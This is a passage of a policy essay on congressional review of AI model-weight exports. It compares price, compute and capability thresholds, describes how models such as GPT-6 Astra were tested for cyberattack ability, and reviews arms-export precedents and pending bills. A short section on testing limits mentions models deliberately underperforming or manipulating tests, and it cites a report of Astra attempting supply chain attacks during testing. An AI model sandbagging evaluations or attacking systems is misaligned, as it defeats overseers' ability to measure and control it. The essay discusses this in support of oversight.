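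Even a yearly review may be too slow. At a sixfold improvement each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^25 in about 15 months. Congress has changed the AECA's dollar thresholds in only four statutes since 1974. Congress could let the Commerce Department adjust a compute threshold, as S. 4456 eventually would for chips, but an administration that disliked the review could then raise the threshold until hardly any model met it.

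Congress should also be careful about copying a figure from these laws, because one that suits a transparency law may not suit an export law. California's figure mainly decides which companies must publish or report safety information, so if it covers a harmless model, the developer has some unnecessary paperwork. Wrongly covering or missing a model is more serious in an export review. If the review covers a harmless model, a customer waits at least 30 days and may buy from someone else. If it misses a dangerous one, the weights leave the country and nobody can recall them.

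### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it can serve as a first filter, picking out models for closer examination. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute is related to ability, developers can estimate it before a model exists, and outsiders can in principle check it. They accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk and should not by itself determine what a developer has to do. In their view, a model above the threshold should trigger a notice and perhaps an evaluation, and the results should inform any restriction.

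A compute threshold fits congressional review fairly well, since a notice only starts the examination. It would also give Congress a warning before there is a buyer, which a dollar threshold cannot do. Under the AECA, the President notifies Congress once he is ready to make a sale. A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations could report it months before it had a model to sell, so committee staff could learn about the model before any customer was waiting for it.

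*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work. Kaplan's figures strengthen that objection to a threshold of 10^26. A first filter can catch too many models, because the next stage can release the harmless ones, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because no one will examine the models it misses. If most of a leading developer's new models fall below 10^26, that figure is too high for a first filter.

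A threshold of 10^25 would be easier to defend on these grounds if the second stage cleared ordinary models in less than a month. It would still need a way to add models that develop dangerous capabilities with less compute. The EU gave its Commission that power, and Congress could give it to the Commerce Department, but officials can use it only with evidence of what those models can do.

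## Could the threshold be set on what a model can do?

A capability threshold would require developers to notify Congress only when they export a model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as break into well-defended computers without human help. The price of the sale and the size of the training run would not matter, so developers would have to report the export of a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train.

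The United States already controls many weapons by what they can do. The US Munitions List determines which goods need an arms export licence, and many of its entries describe performance. Body armour, for example, is on the list if it can stop armour-piercing rifle rounds, whatever its price. Price mostly matters later, when it determines which sales Congress sees.

Testing a model is much harder than testing armour, though. A laboratory can shoot at a plate and see whether the bullet goes through, but no single test settles whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

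### What the threshold would say

Most existing capability thresholds come from AI companies, which use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The table lists paraphrases of four, three from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the one on computer attacks from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

| Danger | Company | When a model meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | It can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
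| New chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | It can take the place of the few hundred or so leading specialists, one of whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Computer attacks | OpenAI | It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
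| Automated AI research | Anthropic | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation |

These definitions are vaguer than the missile rule of 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. OpenAI does not put a number on "many" systems, and Anthropic does not define "significantly". Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A company can tolerate this vagueness when deciding on its own precautions, but an exporter that could be penalised for failing to report a sale would need a clearer rule.

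Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares what a team could do with the model's help to what it could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed comparison, each new model might seem to add little because older models already provided most of the help. An export review would probably need to compare a model with those that anyone can download today, since a refused buyer could use those instead.

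*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes these company policies as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their thresholds but lets each company choose its own. Letting companies choose would work badly for notices to Congress, because the most cautious developer would have to send the most.

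### The government's classified tests

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set a capability threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of the model's ability to attack computers. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, much as an arms manufacturer can ask the State Department whether a product is on the Munitions List. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

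Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the programme voluntary in name only. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order, and the think tank argues that other developers took this as a threat.

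The administration finished the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covered as an unknown. The NSA's deputy director had also declined to say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

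Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. Hiding the threshold from Congress is harder to justify. If notices depended on the NSA's finding, members who received none could not tell whether no dangerous models were going abroad or the agency had set the threshold too high. The committees could receive the threshold and the results in classified form, as they already do with some details of arms sales.

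Even a secret threshold is better than none. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", named two models. Other developers could not tell from it whether their own models would be named next.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, shows how one developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

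The developer first chooses which dangers to test for. OpenAI's main concern with Astra was cyberattacks. These are easier to test for than most dangers, because testers can have a model attack a real program and see whether it succeeds. For biological weapons, they have to use substitutes, such as expert questions or harmless laboratory tasks.

OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessments. In one assessment, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system. Within 12 hours it had also written a working attack that could give a user with limited access more control over the machine, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The attack worked on a hardened kernel, which is an operating system's core with extra defences.

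OpenAI also worked with Irregular, an outside security laboratory, which describes its tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The main test set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges based on real systems and grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 (38 per cent), while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15 per cent). Astra's successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

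Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance. A model that fails in one short attempt without tools may succeed with a debugger and several hours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit flaws "with the right tools and access". If a developer wanted to export the weights, testers would also have to remove the model's safeguards, because the buyer could do the same.

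The next decision is where to set the threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By the time of release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical.

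OpenAI's definition refers to "hardened" systems, and Irregular found that the model had no success against fully hardened ones. This doesn't contradict the operating system assessment, which used different targets. But a seller that wanted to avoid a notice could have cited Irregular's result to argue that the model fell short of the definition. Congress could make this harder by requiring a notice unless the tests rule the ability out, which is roughly the standard OpenAI used in August.

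Finally, someone has to certify the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns a group of the company's own leaders to oversee the process and recommend safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Anthropic requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

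OpenAI did place its own model in the most serious category, so developers will sometimes report unwelcome results. But the finding did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra 27 days after the August announcement, once it had tightened its security and paused some internal work. A developer that expected its finding to start a 30-day congressional review, and perhaps cost it a sale, would have a stronger reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favour. For an export law, government testers or private testers whom the seller does not choose or pay would be more credible.

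### What the tests can miss

Testing can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

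Suppose another model can complete the task once in every ten attempts on average. Testers who ran it ten times would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of seeing only failures, and could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. A buyer who ran it 50 times would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

Success in a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing the attack there does not prove that a model could break into a well-run bank's network.

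Scores also depend on how testers run the tests. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6 per cent for the same model on expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite. This small difference may come from the choice of tasks or the number of attempts, but if the law had set the threshold at 70 per cent, the difference would have decided whether Congress received a notice.

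A model's score also depends on how many tokens it can use. AISI let models use up to 2.5 million tokens on each attempt in one set of tests and up to 50 million in another. If the law didn't set a token limit for the tests, a developer could keep its model's score down by stopping each attempt early.

The model might also do badly on purpose, which would be more troubling. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance as a subject for research. Testers can look for it by briefly training the model on similar tasks, because a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability.

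A model's abilities can also improve, or be discovered, after its release. AISI found that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Congress would therefore have to decide when an improved model needs a new notice.

Researchers sometimes find new abilities in a model that has not changed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new cryptographic attacks that researchers found in July 2026 using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. But if Anthropic had sold the model's weights in April, a notice based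 on its tests up to then would probably not have mentioned these attacks.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed more serious findings. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government but did not publish their methods or the exact dates.

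They made these discoveries with unreleased models, so testing before release did give some warning. A standard set of tests probably would not have, because such tests mostly use problems whose answers the testers know, and nobody knew these weaknesses existed. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a flaw in the mathematics itself rather than in a particular system. The companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial models, so they evidently do not think the risk is limited to unreleased ones.

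### Comparing price, compute and capability

Unlike the other thresholds, a capability threshold keeps describing the same danger while more and more models meet it. The Decoder reports that on AISI's 70 cyber tasks, two models with published weights matched the best closed models from four to five months earlier. At the start of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that published models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. If they do, Congress could soon be reviewing sales of closed models for a capability that anyone can get by downloading a published one.

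| | Price | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty before the deal | High, since buyer and seller must agree on it | High for the developer, which plans the run in advance | Low until testing ends, and later discoveries can change the answer |
| Ease of checking | Easy, from the contract | Moderate, with access to training records | Hard, because it takes the model, skilled testers and a lot of computing |
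| Ease of avoidance | Easy, by splitting an order | Easy, by training efficiently, distilling a larger model or leaving some training to the buyer | Easy if the seller runs the tests, harder if the government does |
| Ageing | Inflation slowly brings in smaller sales | Larger training runs and better methods pull in opposite directions | Tests become too easy, and free models catch up |
| Link to harm | Weak, especially for weights | Moderate and changing | Strong, if the tests resemble real attacks |

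A developer could also stay below a capability threshold by removing the dangerous ability, for example by leaving certain biology papers out of the training data. This would serve the law's purpose if the ability were really gone, so testers would have to check whether a buyer could restore it with a little extra training.

Of the three, capability has by far the closest link to harm, and only a capability threshold could cover a small, cheap model because it is dangerous. But a developer negotiating a sale needs to know whether the law applies, and under a capability threshold it might not find out until late in the negotiations. For that reason alone, Congress would be unwise to rely on test results without some simpler rule about which models need testing.

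### Using compute to select models for testing

If training compute served as the first filter, test results could decide which exports need a notice. The procedure might work like this:

1. A developer reports any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It also reports smaller models that it has distilled from a model already over the capability threshold.
2. Government testers examine the finished model with its safeguards removed.
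3. If they find the dangerous ability or cannot rule it out, the developer needs a licence to export the weights, and Congress receives a notice before the licence takes effect.

Suppose a developer finishes twelve models in a year. Five exceed 10^25 operations, and a sixth is a small model distilled from a dangerous one. The government tests these six and finds that two meet the capability threshold. Congress then receives notices only when the developer wants to export those two, and skilled testers do not spend weeks on the remaining six models.

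Developers would know in advance which models they had to submit, and the committees would not receive many filings on harmless large models. The Commerce Department would need other evidence, such as a report from a security researcher, to call in for review a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 operations.

If a law required a notice only for models that exceeded 10^25 operations and also failed the tests, officials could not notify Congress about a smaller model even after finding it dangerous. Compute should therefore determine only which models developers must submit for testing, not whether a dangerous model requires a notice.

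The White House's plan may have a similar weakness. It would exempt lower-cost models with open weights, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Cheap open models are now only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and a test can make a difference only before a developer publishes the weights. The exemption would, however, spare small developers some work.

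## How could Congress review exports of AI models?

Suppose an American developer wants to install the weights of its newest frontier model in the United Arab Emirates, in a data centre that a local cloud company owns and runs. As of December 2026 it would not normally need a licence. The example below assumes that Congress has changed the law and copied the procedure for commercial arms sales as closely as possible:

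- The Commerce Department must license any export of weights if government testers have found a specified dangerous ability in the model. They have found one in this model.
- Notices go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as they do for arms.
- The review period is 30 days, and Congress can block the licence by joint resolution of disapproval.
- The department tells the committees about the application in confidence 30 days before the formal notice, the middle of the range for arms.
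- No committee leader places a hold, the President does not declare an emergency, and Congress is in session throughout.

The assumption that there would be an informal stage is the least safe of these, because that stage depends on the department's goodwill. Without an informal stage, the committees might not hear of the export until the formal notice arrived.

### From first notice to licence

| Date in 2027 | Day | What happens |
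|---|---|---|
| 1 February | −30 | The department informs the two committees in confidence |
| 3 March | 0 | It sends the formal notice to the committees and the Speaker of the House |
| 4 March | 1 | A senator introduces a joint resolution of disapproval, which goes to the Foreign Relations Committee |
| 14 March | 11 | The committee's ten days end without a report |
| 15 March | 12 | The senator moves to discharge the resolution from the committee and wins after an hour's debate |
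| 16 March | 13 | The Senate debates the resolution for up to ten hours, with no amendments, and passes it by 54 to 46 |
| 17 March | 14 | The resolution reaches the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which does nothing |
| 2 April | 30 | The department issues the licence |

In February the deal is still easy to change. Committee staff might ask who holds the encryption keys for the weights, whether Emirati law lets the government seize the machines, and whether the cloud company has Chinese customers. The developer could agree to keep the keys in the United States before anyone announces the deal.

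After the formal notice, opponents have less than the full 30 days to act. The committee's ten days start when a senator introduces the resolution, so taking a week to write one uses up a week of the review period. A recess can leave even less time, because some adjournments pause the committee's ten days but not the review period, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The House is a bigger obstacle. The AECA gives members no way to force the resolution out of the Foreign Affairs Committee, although they could bring it up ahead of most other business if the committee reported it. The ordinary discharge petition is too slow, because a committee must first have held a measure for 30 legislative days. The committee could therefore prevent a vote even if a majority of the whole House favoured the resolution.

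Even a cooperative House would struggle to finish in time. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If Congress sent him the resolution on 20 March, only four days after the Senate's vote, he could veto it on 1 April. Both houses would then have one day to override the veto, which requires a two-thirds vote in each.

### Thirty days and the pace of releases

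Leading developers now replace their best models every few months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and customers were using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by 12 June, six to ten weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, two or three months after the restricted release of GPT-5.6. The informal and formal stages of an arms review together take 50 to 70 days, so the developer in the example might have a better model at home by the time it could install the reviewed one abroad.

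That would disappoint the Emirati partner, but the review would still serve a purpose. The older model would retain the ability that worried the testers, and a delay of one generation would help the United States keep its lead. The review would not affect the model's release in America or customers' access to it over the internet.

Developers do regard weeks as valuable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei called that delay "very substantial", explaining that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that can tolerate such a delay can probably tolerate a 30-day review, which would hold up one installation rather than a whole new model.

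The developer could also start the review process early. Preparing a secure data centre takes months, and the committees could examine the site, the owner and the contract during that time. Only the review of test results would have to wait until the model was finished.

### After the weights have been copied

Congress can legislate against an arms sale until delivery, which is often years away. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti 2025), a law journal note on arms exports, reports that the administration used an emergency waiver in February 2025 to sell Israel bombs and guidance kits worth $675.7 million, and expected deliveries to start in 2028. The waiver eliminated Congress's review period, but Congress still had about three years to legislate.

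Weights travel much faster. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 27 minutes. If the department issues the licence on the morning of 2 April, the weights can be in the Emirates by noon. Congress could pass a law in May ordering the developer to erase its copy there, but nobody could be sure that the cloud company, the government or a thief had not made another.

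The review period matters more for model weights than for missiles because Congress may have no later chance to block the export. Thirty days is too short for Congress to pass a resolution and override a veto. A 60-day period would have just covered the Senate's 1986 vote on overriding President Reagan's veto, though a successful override would have needed the House as well.

A fixed review period of 60 days would be legally safer than keeping the 30 days and letting both houses extend them by resolution. Such an extension would delay a licence before the President had signed or vetoed the resolution, which is probably unconstitutional after *Chadha*. Congress could limit the 60 days to full copies that the developer does not control. For weights on machines that the developer can lock or wipe, 30 days may be enough.

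Section 36(i) of the AECA is another useful precedent. For government arms sales, it lets the chair and ranking member of either committee request 30 days' notice before the items ship. If they could request the same notice for model weights, Congress would know when a developer was about to use a licence it had received a year earlier, by which time the data centre might have a new owner.

### When the model changes after the notice

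Suppose Congress applied the 45-day notice for upgraded weapons in section 36(b)(5) of the AECA to the Emirati installation, and the developer finished an improved version every four weeks. The second update would be ready 17 days before the developer could install the first. The copy in the Emirates would always be 45 days behind the American one, and the committees would receive 13 reports a year about a single model.

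The rule could also make the foreign copy less safe. If someone found a jailbreak, the developer would want to fix it everywhere that day. A fix to the safeguards does not make the model more capable, so it could fall outside the rule, but developers often combine such fixes with other improvements that could fall under it. Congress would need to exempt urgent security fixes and let the department check them afterwards.

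The first notice could include the results of the government's tests, which would set a ceiling for ordinary updates. The developer could install any update that stayed within those results and list the changes in a quarterly report. A new review period would begin only if testers found another dangerous ability or a large improvement in a known one. The testers would have to examine updates quickly, perhaps within a few days, and would sometimes miss things.

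A rule about updates would not help when researchers discover a new ability in an unchanged model, as they did with Mythos Preview's attacks on cryptography. Congress could require the developer to report such a discovery and grant the licence only on condition that the developer can still switch the model off. That condition would work for the Emirati data centre as long as the developer controlled the machines, but the developer could not switch off a full copy held by someone else.

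### How many notices?

The number of notices depends on what each one covers. The table assumes that American developers together produce ten models a year that meet the threshold, and that each model goes to 40 data centres across 15 countries.

| One notice for each | Notices a year | What the committees could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 400 | The few important cases among hundreds of routine ones |
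| Model and country | 150 | The company that runs the machines, unless the notice lists every site |
| Model | 10 | Where the weights are going |
| Country | 15 | Which models are going there and what they can do |

One notice for each model and country seems the best compromise. Giroti writes that hundreds of proposed arms sales a year require notice to Congress, so 150 more would be a real but not absurd burden. The notice would have to list the sites and their owners. A later addition should require a new notice if the new owner is a foreign government or has ties to one. Otherwise a developer could pass review with a harmless customer and then add a worrying one.

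Congress could reduce the number further by exempting trusted countries, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. The AECA's list of favoured buyers would be a poor guide, because Congress chose those countries as military allies. For AI models, an alliance matters less than data centres that are secure against theft and courts that would protect the developer from seizure of the weights.

### What could the committees be told, and could they judge it?

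An unclassified notice could identify the developer, the model, the country, the sites and the kind of danger the testers found. A classified annex could contain the test scores, the weaknesses in the data centre's security and the intelligence agencies' view of the owner. The committees would not need the working attacks that the model produced during testing, and a leak of those would do more harm than most exports.

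Secrecy would affect how senators vote. In the example, 100 senators vote on 16 March, but most of them serve on neither the Foreign Relations Committee nor any other panel that follows AI closely. If the only serious evidence is in the annex, opponents cannot use it in public debate, and senators who have not read the annex will tend to follow party leaders.

Committee staff with experience of arms sales could judge much of the case. They know how to ask whether a buyer will pass equipment to China, and the same question applies to model weights. They could not repeat the tests, because that takes the model itself, a lot of computing power and people who know how to attack software. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and 30 days is too short to hire outside experts, get them security clearances and receive their advice.

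The committees would therefore depend on whoever had tested the model. If the tester was an agency under a President who wanted the export, they would need a second opinion. For chips, S. 4456 lets the Director of National Intelligence submit a separate assessment. For models, the independent evaluators whom some developers now allow inside their companies could send the committees their own reports. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, similarly says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) that AI regulation in general needs expertise "not owned by AI companies".

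### Making silence a refusal

Under the arrangements described so far, the licence goes ahead unless Congress stops it. Congress could instead require a joint resolution of approval before the export can proceed. In the Emirati case, the committee's inaction on 17 March would then have blocked the export instead of allowing it.

A House bill already proposes congressional review for chip exports. H.R. 5022, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025, would block each shipment of advanced chips to China until the Commerce Department approved it after a security review and Congress passed a joint resolution for that shipment. According to congress.wiki, the bill has exceptions for humanitarian uses, American embassies and consulates, and chips returned after repair, and it would expire after three years. In practice it would be close to a ban, since few members would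 want to vote for sending chips to China.

The idea is much older for arms. In 1986, then-Senator Joe Biden proposed it for controversial sales, which he defined by price and buyer. In 2021, Senator Chris Murphy's National Security Powers Act and a House bill by Representative James McGovern revived it for large sales, exempting those to NATO members and a list of close partners. McGovern's version would cover sales of more than $14 million of certain weapons, including tanks, aircraft and air-to-ground munitions. A declared emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved an extension.

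Giroti supports these bills and argues that the President would consult Congress earlier if he needed its votes. She says requiring approval would lower the number of senators needed from 67 to 51. But these figures aren't comparable, because 67 is the number opponents need to override a veto and 51 is the number supporters would need to approve a sale. Opponents could block a sale by defeating the approval resolution in one chamber or keeping it from a vote.

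An approval rule would give Congress more power than it lost in *Chadha*. Either house could block a sale by refusing to approve it, whereas the 1974 law required both houses to object. Biden said approval was the only way to keep "the same degree of control", which understates the change. The rule is still constitutional, because the President would have no power to make a sale until Congress passed an ordinary law granting it.

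Opponents of approval worry about workload and deadlock. Giroti cites an estimate from a group of campaigning organisations that Murphy's bill would require votes on about 60 arms cases a year, many of which Congress could combine. In the example with ten models and 15 countries, 150 separate votes would be unworkable, but one resolution for each model, listing every country, would require only ten. If countries were combined, though, a dispute over the Emirates could hold up an uncontroversial installation in Norway.

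Giroti responds to concerns about deadlock by pointing out that Congress quickly approved arms for Ukraine, and by arguing that a sale which cannot win a majority may deserve to fail. Ukraine is weak evidence about routine business, because those votes came during a war and had strong support in both parties. The second argument is fair when members have considered a sale and rejected it, but an ordinary hosting licence is more likely to fail because nobody finds time for it. A guaranteed vote within, say, 45 days would solve much of this problem. Without that guarantee, 41 senators could also stop an export by filibuster.

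Requiring congressional approval makes most sense for exporting a full copy of a dangerous model to a buyer outside a small group of trusted countries. Nobody can undo such an export, and there should be few of them. Requiring approval for the Emirati installation would be harder to justify if the developer kept the keys and could wipe the machines.

### Plans that leave the decision to the executive

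The leading proposals for frontier models would give new powers to government agencies and little or nothing to Congress. In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI self-improvement, and control over the industry's pace.

Under the plan Stanton describes, agencies or testers they license would examine each frontier model, and the government could block its release, or its use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. Companies would report serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Stanton doesn't mention any notice to Congress.

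Amodei accepts congressional review of some exports. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei backs the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills. For model weights, Amodei's essay calls for strong security and measures against distillation, which address theft and copying but not a licensed installation in a friendly country. An earlier plan, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also favours government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

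Members of the House have proposed other powers:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down, as Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains.
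- A draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

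None of these measures is known to require notice to Congress before a developer exports a model. The Kill Switch Act could still restrict exports indirectly. If its duty to keep a model stoppable applied to copies abroad, giving a foreign customer the weights might become unlawful.

Agencies have the advantage of employing the testers, and they can act within a day and change a licence when a new model appears. An administrative process with published standards would also have spared Anthropic much of what happened in June. But such a process mainly protects companies from wrongful refusals, because a developer that loses its licence can go to court. Notice to Congress is most useful when an agency wrongly approves an export, because the developer then has no reason to complain and outsiders usually have no right to sue. Notice would also fit easily into Amodei's plan, since the agency could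 send the committees the findings it had already written.

The President could veto any of these plans. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards lighter rules. Lieu, who is joining the House Democratic leadership, wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A review that limits the President's own decisions would probably meet even more resistance than a bill that gives his departments new powers. Its supporters might have to put it in a defence bill, as they did with chips.

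### Delay, lost sales, politics and the President

Congress moves much more slowly than AI developers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. This slowness is a strong objection to an approval rule, under which no export can go ahead until Congress acts. It is a much weaker objection to a disapproval rule, because the licence goes ahead on a fixed date even if Congress never discusses it. A developer may well prefer a known wait of 30 or 60 days to an agency review with no deadline.

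Developers would also fear losing customers to Chinese models with published weights, and a competitor could use the uncertainty in its sales pitch. But customers could use the American model over the internet during the review. Some buyers want a local copy so that Washington cannot cut them off, and any review that satisfied them would give up the control that makes hosting safer.

Votes on models could become as political as votes on arms. Senators might treat the resolution of 16 March as a verdict on the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, or on a chief executive they dislike. Models would also add commercial rivalry, because several American companies sell close substitutes and each would gain from a delay to a rival's licence. Congress could reduce the incentive to seek such delays by requiring the same test results for every model and by letting a resolution block a destination for all models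 of similar ability, from any company. It could not keep lobbyists away from the committees during the informal stage, when outsiders would not see their requests.

The President's defenders would argue that he needs to negotiate in private and speak for the country with one voice. Giroti takes this objection seriously for arms, where a public dispute can damage an alliance, but answers that excluding the public's representatives from such decisions erodes trust in government. Model exports raise a further difficulty because access to American AI may be part of a larger deal over chips, energy or military bases, and a vote against one licence could disrupt the rest of the deal. A disapproval procedure leaves the President free to negotiate that deal and, in most cases, to carry it out over Congress's objection. An approval rule would require him to tell the Emirates that his offer depended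 on a vote, as American presidents already do when they negotiate treaties.
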